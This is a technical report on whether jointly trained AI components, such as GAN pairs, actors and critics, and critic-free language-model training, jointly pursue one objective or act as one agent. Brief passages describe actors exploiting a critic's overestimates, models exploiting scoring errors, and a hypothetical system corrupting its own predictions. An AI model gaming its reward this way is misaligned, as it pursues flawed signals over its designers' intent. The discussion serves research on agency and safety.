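# Jointly trained AI components with opposed or distinct objectives

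## What it means for jointly trained parts to share one objective

Many machine-learning systems consist of two or more parts that learn at the same time, each by its own measure of success. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces images while another learns to tell them from photographs, and the first improves by fooling the second. In an actor-critic pair, one part chooses actions and the other estimates the future reward. Other systems combine a manager that sets tasks with workers that carry them out, or a program that writes exercises with another that solves them. In this report, a composite is any system of this kind. The parts' measures of success may conflict or merely differ, which raises the question of whether the composite as a whole works toward any one objective.

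A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does, and training lowers it; a reward is a number that training raises. The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its slope, recomputes the slopes and repeats, so the loss keeps falling until the slopes reach zero. In a composite, each part has its own loss, which usually depends on the other parts' parameters as well. Each part follows the gradient of its own loss with respect to its own parameters, treating the other parts' parameters as fixed. The steps of all the parts together are called the joint update.

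Game theorists would call the parts players. A part plays a best response when no other setting of its parameters would lower its loss while the other parts stay fixed. If every part does so at once, the composite is at a Nash equilibrium. A game is zero-sum when the losses always add up to zero, so with two parts, one can lower its loss only by raising the other's.

Jointly trained parts could stay at an equilibrium once they reached it, but the definition of an equilibrium does not guarantee that training will reach one. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that seven decades of research have produced no learning rule that both needs little computation at each step and is certain to reach an equilibrium in every game. Proofs of convergence typically cover special classes of games. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that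 a general rule of this kind would imply an efficient way to compute equilibria, which would contradict a standard assumption of complexity theory. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, note that a Nash equilibrium need not even exist with the irregular losses of neural networks. They define a local version, in which no part can gain by a small change, but reject it as a target because gradient descent can move away from such a point. They instead look for stable fixed points, where all the gradients in the joint update are zero and a small displacement does not, to a first approximation, grow.

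The question is of interest partly because of a proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). Drexler argued that highly capable AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, instead of one agent with plans of its own. This depends on the services not merging into such an agent. Drexler calls the case for treating any system of rational agents as a single agent "extraordinarily weak". There is no canonical way to add up the utilities of several agents, and agents with separate aims can end up with one outcome when all of them would prefer another. A system can even be designed so that its parts compete, and Drexler gives generative adversarial networks as an example.

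A further argument, that fixed functions cannot negotiate or adapt to one another's purposes, carries less weight for composites, because jointly trained parts adapt to one another at every step of training and become fixed only when training stops. Drexler also grants that agent-like behaviour could emerge without anyone intending it. Whether parts that learn together stay separate therefore depends on the design, especially the losses.

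The phrase "one optimizer" can refer to three different claims. One is that the joint update in training descends a single function, so the parts move as one larger network with one loss would, however different their separate losses look. A second is that a model with one decision-maker and one goal correctly predicts how the composite responds when someone changes its environment. The single-agent test checks this second claim by observing those responses, so its result can differ from a conclusion about the losses.

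The third claim is that the frozen network has a goal of its own after training, one it would pursue in circumstances that training never covered. Neither of the other claims implies this. Training a single network on a single loss trivially descends one function, but whether the resulting network pursues anything remains an open question. Drexler similarly distinguishes a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which performs no actions, from the agent it produces, which doesn't learn by acting. The cases that follow, from adversarial networks to language models that set themselves tasks, test only the first two claims.

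### The single-function test

Take two parts with one parameter each, x and y, and losses ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. The joint update collects the slope of the first loss in x and the slope of the second loss in y:

ξ = (∂ℓ₁/∂x, ∂ℓ₂/∂y)

Training subtracts a small multiple of ξ from (x, y). The test is whether some function φ(x, y) has ξ as its gradient. If such a function exists, it is called a potential function, and the two parts together perform ordinary gradient descent on it. Letcher and colleagues stress that in general there is no reason to expect one.

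Nobody has to guess at φ to find out. Differentiating ξ once more gives a square matrix J, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th slope changes as the j-th parameter changes. With two parameters its rows are

(∂²ℓ₁/∂x², ∂²ℓ₁/∂x∂y) and (∂²ℓ₂/∂y∂x, ∂²ℓ₂/∂y²).

The diagonal entries of J measure how each part's slope changes as that part moves. The other two measure how the slope that x follows changes with y, and how the slope that y follows changes with x. If ξ is the gradient of one function, these two entries are the same mixed second derivative, so they are equal and J is symmetric. The converse also holds when the parameters can take any values. If J is symmetric everywhere, integrating ξ along any path from the origin to a given point gives the same total, which defines φ at that point.

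Like any square matrix, J splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part A = (J − Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Letcher and colleagues use this split to identify two pure types of composite. If A is zero everywhere, the composite is a potential game, a class that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1996. If S is zero everywhere, it is a Hamiltonian game. The second name comes from classical mechanics, where a frictionless system conserves its energy. A Hamiltonian game conserves half the squared length of the joint update, ½‖ξ‖². With infinitely small steps, training moves along the level curves of this quantity, so it can circle forever. A is therefore the rotational part of the joint update. Most composites have both a symmetric and an antisymmetric part.

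### Three examples with two parameters

**Different losses, one potential.** Let ℓ₁ = x²/2 + xy/2 and ℓ₂ = y²/2 + xy/2. The losses differ: at x = 1, y = 0 the first is 1/2 and the second is zero. The joint update is (x + y/2, y + x/2), and J has rows (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1). This is symmetric, and the potential is

φ = x²/2 + y²/2 + xy/2.

Training descends the potential φ to the equilibrium at the origin. Two different losses can share this potential because φ equals ℓ₁ plus y²/2, and the first part does not control y, so the extra term never enters its gradient. Similarly, φ equals ℓ₂ plus x²/2, and the second part does not control x.

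The potential is not the sum of the losses, and it can fall while both losses stay constant. Suppose training starts at x = 1, y = −1, where both losses are zero. They stay at zero all the way to the origin, because each part's own movement lowers its loss by as much as the other part's movement raises it. The potential meanwhile falls from 1/2 to 0, which a plot of only the two losses would not show.

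**Pure rotation.** Let ℓ₁ = xy and ℓ₂ = −xy, the zero-sum game that Letcher and colleagues use as their minimal example. The joint update is (y, −x), J has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and S is zero. The only equilibrium is the origin. The joint update is always perpendicular to the line from the origin to the current point, so with infinitely small steps the point circles the origin and both losses oscillate without any trend.

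Training steps have finite size, and a step at right angles to the radius always ends slightly farther from the equilibrium. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 0.1² = 1.01. After 100 steps, or a little over one and a half turns, the distance has been multiplied by 1.01⁵⁰, an increase of about 64%. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. Taking 1,000 steps of size 0.01 covers about the same number of turns and increases the distance by about 5%.

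Letcher and colleagues' remedy, symplectic gradient adjustment, adds a multiple of Aᵀξ to the joint update. In this game Aᵀξ equals (x, y), so subtracting it moves the point straight toward the origin. If the multiple is one, the corrected update is (x + y, y − x).

The losses ℓ₁ = x²/2 + xy and ℓ₂ = y²/2 − xy produce exactly that update without any correction. J has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Its symmetric part is the identity matrix, which pulls the point straight toward the origin, and its antisymmetric part is the rotation from the previous example, so the point spirals inward. Each step of size 0.1 multiplies the distance from the origin by about 0.906, and 100 steps reduce it to roughly a twenty-thousandth. No function has (x + y, y − x) as its gradient, so the composite fails the single-function test. It still converges as reliably as the first example, so convergence is poor evidence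 of a shared objective.

The rotation still limits the step size. If the losses are x²/2 + kxy and y²/2 − kxy, where k sets the strength of the interaction, the path spirals inward only if the step size stays below 2/(1 + k²). This limit is 1 for k = 1 and about 0.02 for k = 10. Letcher and colleagues describe the same difficulty for games in general, where rotational forces can require learning rates so small that training becomes impractically slow.

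Whether losses produce rotation depends on whether the two cross-terms agree, not on whether the losses sum to zero. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same work, gives the losses x² + y² and −(x² + y²). These sum to zero but have the potential x² − y². The first part drives x to zero and the second drives y away from zero, and neither affects the other's slope. Conversely, for nonzero constants a and b, the losses x(y − b) and −(x − a)y form a Hamiltonian game but do not sum to zero. With more parts, calling a game zero-sum no longer distinguishes it, since any game becomes zero-sum when someone adds an idle player whose loss is minus the sum of all the others.

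### Rescaled losses and falling quantities

Even the cross-terms can mislead. Take ℓ₁ = x²/2 + xy and ℓ₂ = y²/2 + 2xy. J has rows (1, 1) and (2, 1), so it is not symmetric and the composite seems to have a rotational part. Now double the first loss. The rows become (2, 2) and (2, 1), the matrix is symmetric, and there is a potential:

φ = x² + y²/2 + 2xy.

Doubling a part's loss doubles the size of that part's gradient steps but does not move the loss's minimum. The original composite was therefore already descending this potential, with the first part taking steps half as large.

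The definition that Balduzzi and colleagues take from Monderer and Shapley allows for this by giving each player a positive weight. A fair version of the single-function test should likewise check whether any fixed positive weights on the losses make the matrix symmetric. For quadratic losses in two parameters, such weights exist when the two cross-terms have the same sign or are both zero. In the pure rotation and in the spiral, the cross-terms are 1 and −1, which no positive weights can make equal, so reweighting the losses cannot remove the rotation. The condition is much harder to meet in large networks, because a single weight per part has to make the cross-terms equal for every pair of parameters at once.

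The potential in the rescaled example has no lowest point, since it falls without limit as x and y grow with opposite signs. Training leaves the origin from almost any starting point nearby, even though the origin is a Nash equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues give the simplest case, where both parts have the identical loss xy. When either variable is zero, changing the other doesn't reduce the loss, so the origin is an equilibrium. It is also a saddle, and gradient descent moves away from it toward ever lower loss. A perfectly shared objective therefore doesn't guarantee that training settles, and the spiral example shows that training can settle without one.

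Evidence that some number fell throughout training deserves even more suspicion. In the spiral, the distance from the origin falls at every step although there is no potential. Such a quantity nearly always exists. Biggar and colleagues recount Charles Conley's theorem that every dynamical system on a closed and bounded space has a function that falls along its paths, except among points to which the system returns, or could return with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) describes every point as either recurrent in this sense or "gradient-like". *α-Rank* (2019), which proposes a way of ranking competing agents, concludes that every game is a "potential" game if one accepts these recurrent sets as solutions in place of equilibria. The theorem holds only trivially for the pure rotation, because every point on the circle recurs and the function is constant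 along it.

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, reach a similar result starting from learning rules. They prove that a wide class of rules that lower some loss can be written as natural gradient descent, meaning steepest descent under a suitable measure of distance between parameter settings. The measure may change from point to point. In the spiral, each training step is 45 degrees off the direct line to the origin. The spiral is steepest descent under the measure their formula gives for that angle, which weights one direction about 5.8 times as heavily as another, with both directions turning as the point moves.

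With so much freedom, any training that makes progress can be described as descending one function. The single-function test is informative because it removes most of that freedom. It requires ordinary coordinates and allows only one constant weight per part, which amounts to choosing each part's learning rate, as engineers already do by hand.

### Distance from the nearest potential game

A yes-or-no test doesn't distinguish a composite with a slight rotational part from one that only rotates. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) provides a measure for finite games, in which each player picks from a list of options and receives a payoff. It uses a graph with one node for every combination of choices. An edge joins two combinations that differ in a single player's choice, and its label is that player's gain from switching. In a potential game, the gains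 around any closed loop add up to zero, just as the changes in height do around a loop on a map.

Candogan and colleagues prove that every finite game is the sum of three components, and that the split is unique:

- The nonstrategic component consists of payoffs that depend only on what the other players do, like the y²/2 that separated φ from ℓ₁ above. It has no effect on anyone's choice.
- The potential component is the part of the graph that fits a map of heights.
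- The harmonic component consists of gains that run round in loops. Rock-paper-scissors has no potential component, and neither does matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

When two players have the same number of options, the potential component comes from the average of their payoffs and the harmonic component from half the difference, apart from a correction that keeps nonstrategic terms out of both. Letcher and colleagues find the same pattern when each loss is a product of the two parts' parameters, with the sum of the losses determining the symmetric part of the matrix and the difference determining the antisymmetric part.

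The size of the harmonic component gives the distance to the nearest potential game. Candogan and colleagues show that if the payoffs of two games differ by at most ε, then at an equilibrium of one game, no player of the other can gain more than 2ε by switching strategies. The equilibria of a potential game are therefore approximate equilibria of any composite close to it, with an error of at most 2ε.

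Their dimension formulas also suggest that adding parts with unrelated payoffs adds far more dimensions for loops than for agreement. With two players and two options each, potential games have three independent dimensions and harmonic games have one. With ten players and two options each, potential games have 1,023 and harmonic games have 4,097.

In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) used the decomposition to define a score. The score is the size of the potential component divided by the summed sizes of the potential and harmonic components, so it runs from 0 for a harmonic game to 1 for a potential game. Matching pennies scores 0. The Shapley game, a classic three-option example in which learning goes in cycles, scores 0.36, and Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to meet but prefer different places,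 scores 0.94.

Bichler and colleagues generated a million random games for each combination of number of players and number of options. Larger games had lower scores on average. They then ran a standard learning rule, online mirror descent, on games from these sets for up to 2,000 iterations. The rule rarely converged to an equilibrium in games that scored below 0.4 and mostly did in games that scored above 0.6. This is a statistical regularity among games with random payoffs, but the designer of a composite does not draw losses at random. In games built from auctions and contests, the threshold for convergence varied among families of games.

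A high score also does not guarantee a good outcome. The Prisoners' Dilemma scores exactly 1 because a single function that rises with every defection perfectly describes both players' incentives. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to the mutual defection that results. A potential gives the direction in which the parts move together, but it need not measure success by the parts' own objectives or their designer's.

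The distance cannot yet be computed for neural networks. Bichler and colleagues compute the projection using matrices whose size grows exponentially with the number of players, and their method requires a finite list of options, whereas a network has continuous parameters. Letcher and colleagues describe their own split as close in spirit to that of Candogan and colleagues but quite different in its details, and they leave a theory covering both settings as an open problem.

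## Actor and critic pairs that together pursue the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards instead of correct examples. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training aims for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Actor-critic methods divide this work between an actor, which holds the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow each action. As in a generative adversarial network, one part learns from the other's output, but the critic's loss does not improve when the actor does badly.

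An actor or a critic could in principle work alone, but Konda and Tsitsiklis describe drawbacks to each in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*. An actor alone has to estimate the slope of its performance from simulated experience. These estimates are noisy, and the actor starts a new one each time the policy changes. A critic alone may estimate the values of actions well, but there is little guarantee that the policy derived from them is close to the best.

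### One round of training

Suppose the critic gives the current state and action a value of 5. The actor takes the action, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a new state, where it picks an action that the critic values at 6. Later rewards usually count for slightly less than immediate ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the first value is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The difference of 1.4 between this target and the old value is the temporal-difference error. The critic corrects part of the error, say a tenth, which raises the first value to 5.14. The actor then shifts its policy toward actions with high values, and the process repeats from the new state.

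The actor and the critic each have a loss that differs from the reward. The critic's loss is the squared error of its predictions, so it has zero loss if it correctly predicts that the actor will receive no reward. The actor is trained to choose actions that the critic values highly, and a mistaken critic can assign values as high as a correct one can.

The single-function test gives a clear result even for a very small pair. Consider a task that lasts one step and offers two actions, where action 0 earns 0.2 on average and action 1 earns 0.9. Let p be the probability that the actor takes action 1, and let the critic be a single number q, its estimate of how much better action 1 is. The losses are

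ℓ_actor = −pq and ℓ_critic = ½(q − 0.7)².

The matrix J has rows (0, −1) and (0, 1). Its cross-terms are −1 and 0, which no positive weights can make equal, so the two parts do not descend any common function. They don't circle either, because the influence runs only from the critic to the actor. Whatever the actor does, q settles at 0.7, and the actor's loss then has a slope of −0.7 in p. The expected reward, 0.2 + 0.7p, has the opposite slope, so the actor ends up maximizing it even though the reward does not appear in the actor's loss.

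### Christiano's puzzle

Whether the pair also acts as one agent turned out to be confusing. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) discusses a puzzle that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2019 about diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. Researchers use these diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to control. With a single decision-maker, the system can have an incentive to control a variable only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from the decision to the measure of success.

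In a one-step task, the action affects the state, and the state determines the reward. The critic's decision is the value it gives each action. The value of the chosen action serves as the prediction, and the critic succeeds if the prediction matches the reward. Together, the actor and critic learn to pick whichever action leads to the rewarding state. Because the actor merely follows the critic's values, it seems reasonable to draw the critic as the only decision-maker, but the resulting diagram implies that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward. In that diagram, the path from the critic's decision to its success runs through the prediction and bypasses both.

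Kenton and colleagues attribute the mistake to leaving the actor out. They define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. To test for this, they pair every variable with its mechanism, the rule that produces it. The state's mechanism is the probability that each action leads to each state, and a decision's mechanism is the decision rule. An experimenter leaves one mechanism free, changes another while holding the rest fixed, and checks whether the free one changes.

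If someone changes how actions affect the state, the critic's rule changes too, because accurate predictions now require different values. The actor's rule stays the same as long as the critic's values are held fixed, since the actor's success depends only on those values. The procedure therefore identifies two agents with different measures of success, so the rule for reading incentives off a single-agent diagram does not apply to the pair.

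Kenton and colleagues also drew a simpler diagram with only the action, the state and the reward. It has one decision-maker, whose goal is the reward, and shows, as expected, that the system has an incentive to influence the state. They called this diagram accurate but less detailed, though they did not prove that leaving out the critic was legitimate.

### An exact version of the single-agent test

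*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) supplies the missing proof. It compares a detailed model, in which each part has its own decision rule, with a simpler model that has fewer variables. One mapping translates outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simpler one, and another translates interventions, which are changes to the mechanisms.

The test applies an intervention to the detailed model and its translation to the simple model. In both models, every decision-maker settles on a best response to the new situation. The detailed model's outcomes, once translated, must then have the same probabilities as the simple model's outcomes. If this holds for every intervention in the dictionary, including the case of no intervention, the simple model is a valid abstraction. It is a strong abstraction if every possible intervention in the simple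 model also corresponds to some intervention in the detailed one.

A decision rule counts as an agent for a given goal if it is a best response in every situation. Every rule meets this condition for a goal that scores all outcomes equally, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if some change in its surroundings changes its behaviour. The definition covers only behaviour, not the system's internal workings.

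According to their Proposition 17, the simple diagram of action, state and reward is a strong abstraction of the one-step actor-critic pair, and the diagram's only decision-maker plays a best response with the reward as its goal. The pair therefore passes the single-agent test but fails the single-function test. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the reverse is also possible, since two parts with the same payoff can fail to act as one agent.

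The proof covers a model with two actions and two states. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 leads there with probability 0.9. The reward is 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. An accurate critic assigns the actions values of 0.2 and 0.9, so the actor takes action 1. If the rewards are swapped, the critic relearns the values as 0.8 and 0.1, and the actor takes action 0. A single agent that maximized the reward directly would make the same two choices.

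Changes to the state's mechanism work the same way. With the original rewards, if action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9, the critic's values become 0.2 for action 0 and 0.1 for action 1. The actor then switches to action 0. It receives no information about the state in this model and switches because the critic's values have changed.

The result changes if the critic stops learning. The third case below swaps the rewards but keeps the critic's old values.

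| Case | Values of actions 0 and 1 | Action of the pair | Chance of reward | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.2 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Rewards swapped, critic relearns | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Rewards swapped, critic frozen | 0.2 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The frozen case does not contradict Proposition 17, because the proposition does not cover freezing or editing the critic. The dictionary of Jørgensen and colleagues covers changes to the action, the state and the reward, but not to the critic, which the simple model leaves out. Anyone who sets the critic's values by hand can steer the actor to either action without changing the reward. The pair acts as one reward-maximizer only in response to changes that the critic has time to learn.

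A less obvious assumption is that the critic's values are correct for both actions. The critic's score does not ensure this, because it depends only on the prediction for the action the actor takes. Suppose the actor always takes action 0, and the critic assigns 0.2 to action 0 and 0 to action 1. The value for action 0 is correct, and changing the value for action 1 would not improve the critic's score. Action 0 also has the higher value, so the actor does not switch. Both parts are playing best responses, yet action 1 would earn 0.9. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this equilibrium by writing the correct values for both actions into the critic's rule. In real training, the critic can learn those values only if the actor keeps trying actions that the critic currently rates poorly.

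### Parts that cannot form an agent

Proposition 16, by contrast, gives conditions that rule out an agent at the higher level. It assumes that the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one, that every part of the supposed agent follows a fixed rule whatever the other mechanisms are, and that the translation of the supposed agent's inputs never merges two different inputs into one. Under these conditions, the supposed agent as a whole doesn't adapt either, so it is not a non-trivial agent.

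The condition on inputs prevents a change in the inputs from being mistaken for a change in how a part responds to them. For example, a part might always output 1 for a red light and 0 for a blue one, while the simple model describes both as "light". If the share of red lights dropped from 90% to 10%, the part's response to light would seem to change from mostly 1 to mostly 0, even though the part still followed the same rule.

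The proposition is of little use for composites in training, because parts that learn together do not follow fixed rules. It does apply after training stops. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. By their definition, the training process of a reinforcement-learning system is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not, because the policy will not adapt if its actions start to affect the world differently. They compare the policy to a thermostat, which keeps following its rule after someone rewires the heater to cool the room. A frozen network that adjusts its actions to what it observes would still have a fixed rule in this sense, because the rule from observations to actions stays the same. The proposition therefore supports fewer conclusions about the safety of a deployed system than it may seem to.

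### Keeping the critic ahead of the actor

Proposition 17 describes parts that have already settled on best responses. Jørgensen and colleagues note that their models do not naturally cover the learning process, in which strategies can cycle. During training, the actor's policy changes constantly, and the values that the critic should have change with it. The classical solution is to have the actor and the critic learn at different speeds.

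Konda and Tsitsiklis shrink the step sizes of both the actor and the critic over time, but they shrink the actor's faster. For example, their conditions allow a step size of k^(−0.6) for the critic and 1/k for the actor at step k. After a million steps, the critic's step size is about 250 times as large as the actor's. The policy then changes so slowly relative to the critic that the critic can stay close to the correct values for the current policy, and the actor's updates nearly always use up-to-date values.

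The critic does not need to get every value right. In the task with two actions, only the difference between the values affects the actor's step, so a critic with values of 5.2 and 5.9 would train the actor as well as one with values of 0.2 and 0.9. Konda and Tsitsiklis prove more generally that the slope of the actor's performance depends on the values only through a set of numbers, one for each of the actor's parameters. A critic whose features include the directions in which the actor can change its policy can supply those numbers even when there are too many states to learn every value.

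They then prove that if the critic spreads each prediction error fully over the preceding steps, the slope of the actor's long-run performance comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, with probability one. If the critic spreads errors less far, the slope repeatedly comes within any chosen distance of zero, provided the spread is long enough. The actor thus behaves like a single learner with one objective, the long-run reward (or in their version, the long-run cost). They assume, among other things, that the policy gives every action a positive probability in every state, which prevents the equilibrium with an untried action. Even when the slope is near zero, the policy may not be the best one, since gradient methods can also stop at a local optimum.

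Either the actor or the critic can learn faster. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) reverses the usual arrangement by making the actor faster, and proves that learning still converges for problems small enough to store in a table. With a fast critic, training resembles policy iteration, which works out the values of a policy before improving it. With a fast actor, it resembles value iteration, in which the policy always picks the best action according to the current values while the values change slowly. In experiments, the two methods were about equal in accuracy and computation. The pair's unity seems to depend more on one part staying close to its best response than on which part does so.

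### The gap between the critic's values and the reward

These conditions do not hold for neural networks, because the critic is no longer linear and engineers do not wait for it to converge. In *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*, Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021) calculate the resulting gap between the actor's objective and the true one. If the actor's objective averages the critic's values over the starting states, the expected reward minus this objective equals the critic's average error (target minus value) over the states and actions that the policy visits.

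The frozen critic in the table illustrates the formula. It gives the actor's choice a value of 0.9, but the true expected reward is 0.1. The difference of −0.8 is the critic's error on action 1.

A critic with a small average error can still mislead the actor, because the actor follows the slope of the critic's estimate. Suppose two actions have true values of 0.2 and 0.9, the critic swaps them, and the actor takes each action half the time. The critic's errors are 0.7 and −0.7, which average to zero, and both its estimate and the true expected reward are 0.55. But as the probability of the second action increases, the true expected reward rises at a rate of 0.7 while the critic's estimate falls at the same rate, so the actor shifts toward the first action, which is worse.

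Even with a perfect critic, an actor that treats the critic's values as constants can miss the slope of the true reward. For example, suppose a starting state has only one action, which leads to a second state where the actor earns a reward of 1 with probability p. The correct value of the starting state is p, so the true slope with respect to p is 1. If the actor's objective is the critic's value for the starting state, its slope is zero because the actor treats that value as a constant. One remedy, used in many actor-critic methods, is to average the slope over all the states that the policy visits, which yields the true slope if the critic is exact.

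Wen and colleagues propose two other corrections. Residual Actor-Critic estimates the gap and adds the missing term to the actor's update. Stackelberg Actor-Critic treats training as a game in which the actor moves first and the critic plays a best response, so the actor's update includes the effect of its change on that response. In the example above, the best response is p, so the update recovers the missing slope of 1. They prove that the Stackelberg update can close the gap under certain assumptions. Both corrections improved the results of Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used method, in a small tabular problem and in simulated control tasks. This suggests that ordinary actor-critic training does not quite follow the slope of the reward, although it usually follows it closely enough to work.

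### How actors exploit their critics

An actor also changes which of the critic's errors matter. Suppose that two actions are both worth 0 and the critic misjudges each by either +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The errors average zero, but the higher of the two estimates is +1 in three cases out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. A system that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick an overrated one.

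An actor that learns by small steps never computes such a maximum, so it was not obvious that the same problem would occur. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that it does. They compare a small step along the slope of the critic's values with a step of the same length along the slope of the true values. The first step leads to the policy that the critic rates higher, although the policy reached by the second has the higher true value. Unless the critic underrates the second policy on average, it must therefore overrate the first.

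The critic's error can grow because its temporal-difference target includes another of its own value estimates. If every estimate exceeds its target by 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total overestimate reaches 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The next actor update also makes an overrated action more likely, and the faulty critic may then reinforce it again.

Fujimoto and colleagues found that the critic in DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, clearly overestimated rewards on two simulated walking robots. Over a million training steps, they compared the critic's average value for 10,000 states with the rewards the policy actually collected over 1,000 episodes. A known remedy, which estimates values using both the current critic and an older copy, did not help much because the actor changes so slowly that the two critics make similar errors.

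TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their values in the target. This can cause underestimates, but they do less harm than overestimates because the actor tends to avoid actions with low values, so the errors do not spread through its updates. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics, which is a practical way to make them learn at different speeds. It outperformed the best earlier methods by a wide margin on seven control tasks.

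These results limit Proposition 17. When the critic overestimates an action's value, its loss increases and further experience tends to correct the error, so the actor and critic are not playing a zero-sum game. But until the error is corrected, the actor chooses that action as readily as one that earns the reward. A model with one reward-maximizing agent would fail to predict those choices.

### Adding the two losses together

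Many implementations let the actor and critic share most of a neural network and train it on the sum of their losses. The network usually still doesn't have a single objective in the ordinary sense, because its training steps don't follow the full gradient of that sum. The actor's loss treats the critic's values as constants, and the critic's loss treats its own targets as constants.

The critic's update already fails the single-function test on its own. Take a state that leads to another state, after which the task ends. Let the values of the two states be v₁ and v₂, the rewards r₁ and r₂, and the discount factor 0.9. If training visits both states equally often, the temporal-difference update is

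(v₁ − r₁ − 0.9v₂, v₂ − r₂).

The earlier state's value moves toward a target that includes the later state's value, but not the reverse. J has rows (1, −0.9) and (0, 1), so the update is not the gradient of any single function, even with separate weights for the two values. When three states lead to one another in a ring, the update also rotates the values, so they spiral toward the correct answer.

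Following the full gradient of the squared error would restore a potential, because J would then be symmetric, with rows (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1.81). Wen and colleagues explain that practitioners rarely do this because, when the next state is random, an unbiased estimate of the full gradient requires two independent samples of what follows the same state and action. Ordinary experience provides only one, so practitioners ignore the gradient of the target.

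Removing the block between actor and critic has a worse effect. Return to the pair with the losses −pq and ½(q − d)², where d is the true advantage of action 1 over action 0. Suppose that d = −0.3, so action 1 is the worse choice. With the block in place, q settles at −0.3 and the actor learns to take action 0. Without it, both parts descend the sum

φ = −pq + ½(q + 0.3)².

For a given p, the lowest sum is now at q = p − 0.3. Always taking action 0 gives q = −0.3 and a sum of 0, while always taking action 1 gives q = 0.7 and a lower sum of −0.7 + 0.5 = −0.2. At the minimum of the shared objective, the actor therefore always chooses the worse action, and the critic rates that action 0.7 better than the alternative. This happens because the false value lowers the actor's loss by more than it raises the critic's. The composite passes the single-function test in this form, but it no longer pursues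 the reward.

### Training language models without a critic

The critic can also be left out. Proximal policy optimization, for years a standard reinforcement learning method for language models, trains a critic alongside the model. The critic predicts the final score of an unfinished answer, and the update favours choices that lead to a better score than predicted. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization, which the company used to train its R1 reasoning model in 2025, replaces the critic's prediction with the average score of several answers the model writes to the same question. Each answer is then scored relative to that average.

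If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong answer a weight of about −0.58. The model has no learned critic whose values could be out of date or whose errors it could exploit, but it can still exploit errors in the scoring.

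This simplification restores a potential, at least in an idealized case with very large groups, fresh answers for every update and no extra penalties. If p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, the average update follows the slope of p, divided by √(p(1 − p)). This equals the slope of 2 arcsin √p, so the sum of 2 arcsin √p over all the questions is a single objective. Unlike the average score, this objective gives a small gain on a question the model answers correctly 1% of the time about five times as much weight as the same gain on a question it answers correctly half the time.

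### Two agents or one agent with a tool

The alignment researcher Abram Demski has argued that the division into actor and critic reflects a basic difference between learning to predict and learning to act. A prediction can be compared with what happened, which shows the direction of the error. An actor gets feedback only on the action it took, so it needs a model of what other actions would have led to in order to determine how to change. Demski therefore expects systems that learn to act to need a separate predictive part, protected from the acting part, which could otherwise improve its apparent success by corrupting the predictions. On this view, the system looks like two agents, one pursuing accuracy and the other utility, and it is strange that one coherent agent should depend on such a split.

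Critic-free training is a counterexample to the strongest version of this argument. REINFORCE, an older method, makes the actions that preceded a high reward more likely without learning any values. It mistakenly credits some actions, but the mistakes tend to average out over many trials. Demski came to regard REINFORCE as a plausible counterexample. However, its learning is noisy, which Konda and Tsitsiklis also give as the main weakness of actors that learn alone.

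Steven Byrnes, also an alignment researcher, objected to the idea that a protected predictor has to be a second agent. A pocket calculator can help people pursue their goals without sharing those goals. Byrnes expects a very capable system to protect the accuracy of its own beliefs because accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal, while a very simple system would be unable to corrupt them. The danger is a system in between, which is capable enough to interfere with its predictions but does not yet understand why it shouldn't. Demski largely accepted this account and conceded that describing the problem in terms of two agents had been overdramatic, since a predictor that follows a gradient toward accuracy does not plan ahead to become more accurate. He still claimed that an agent needs a part it cannot freely manipulate.

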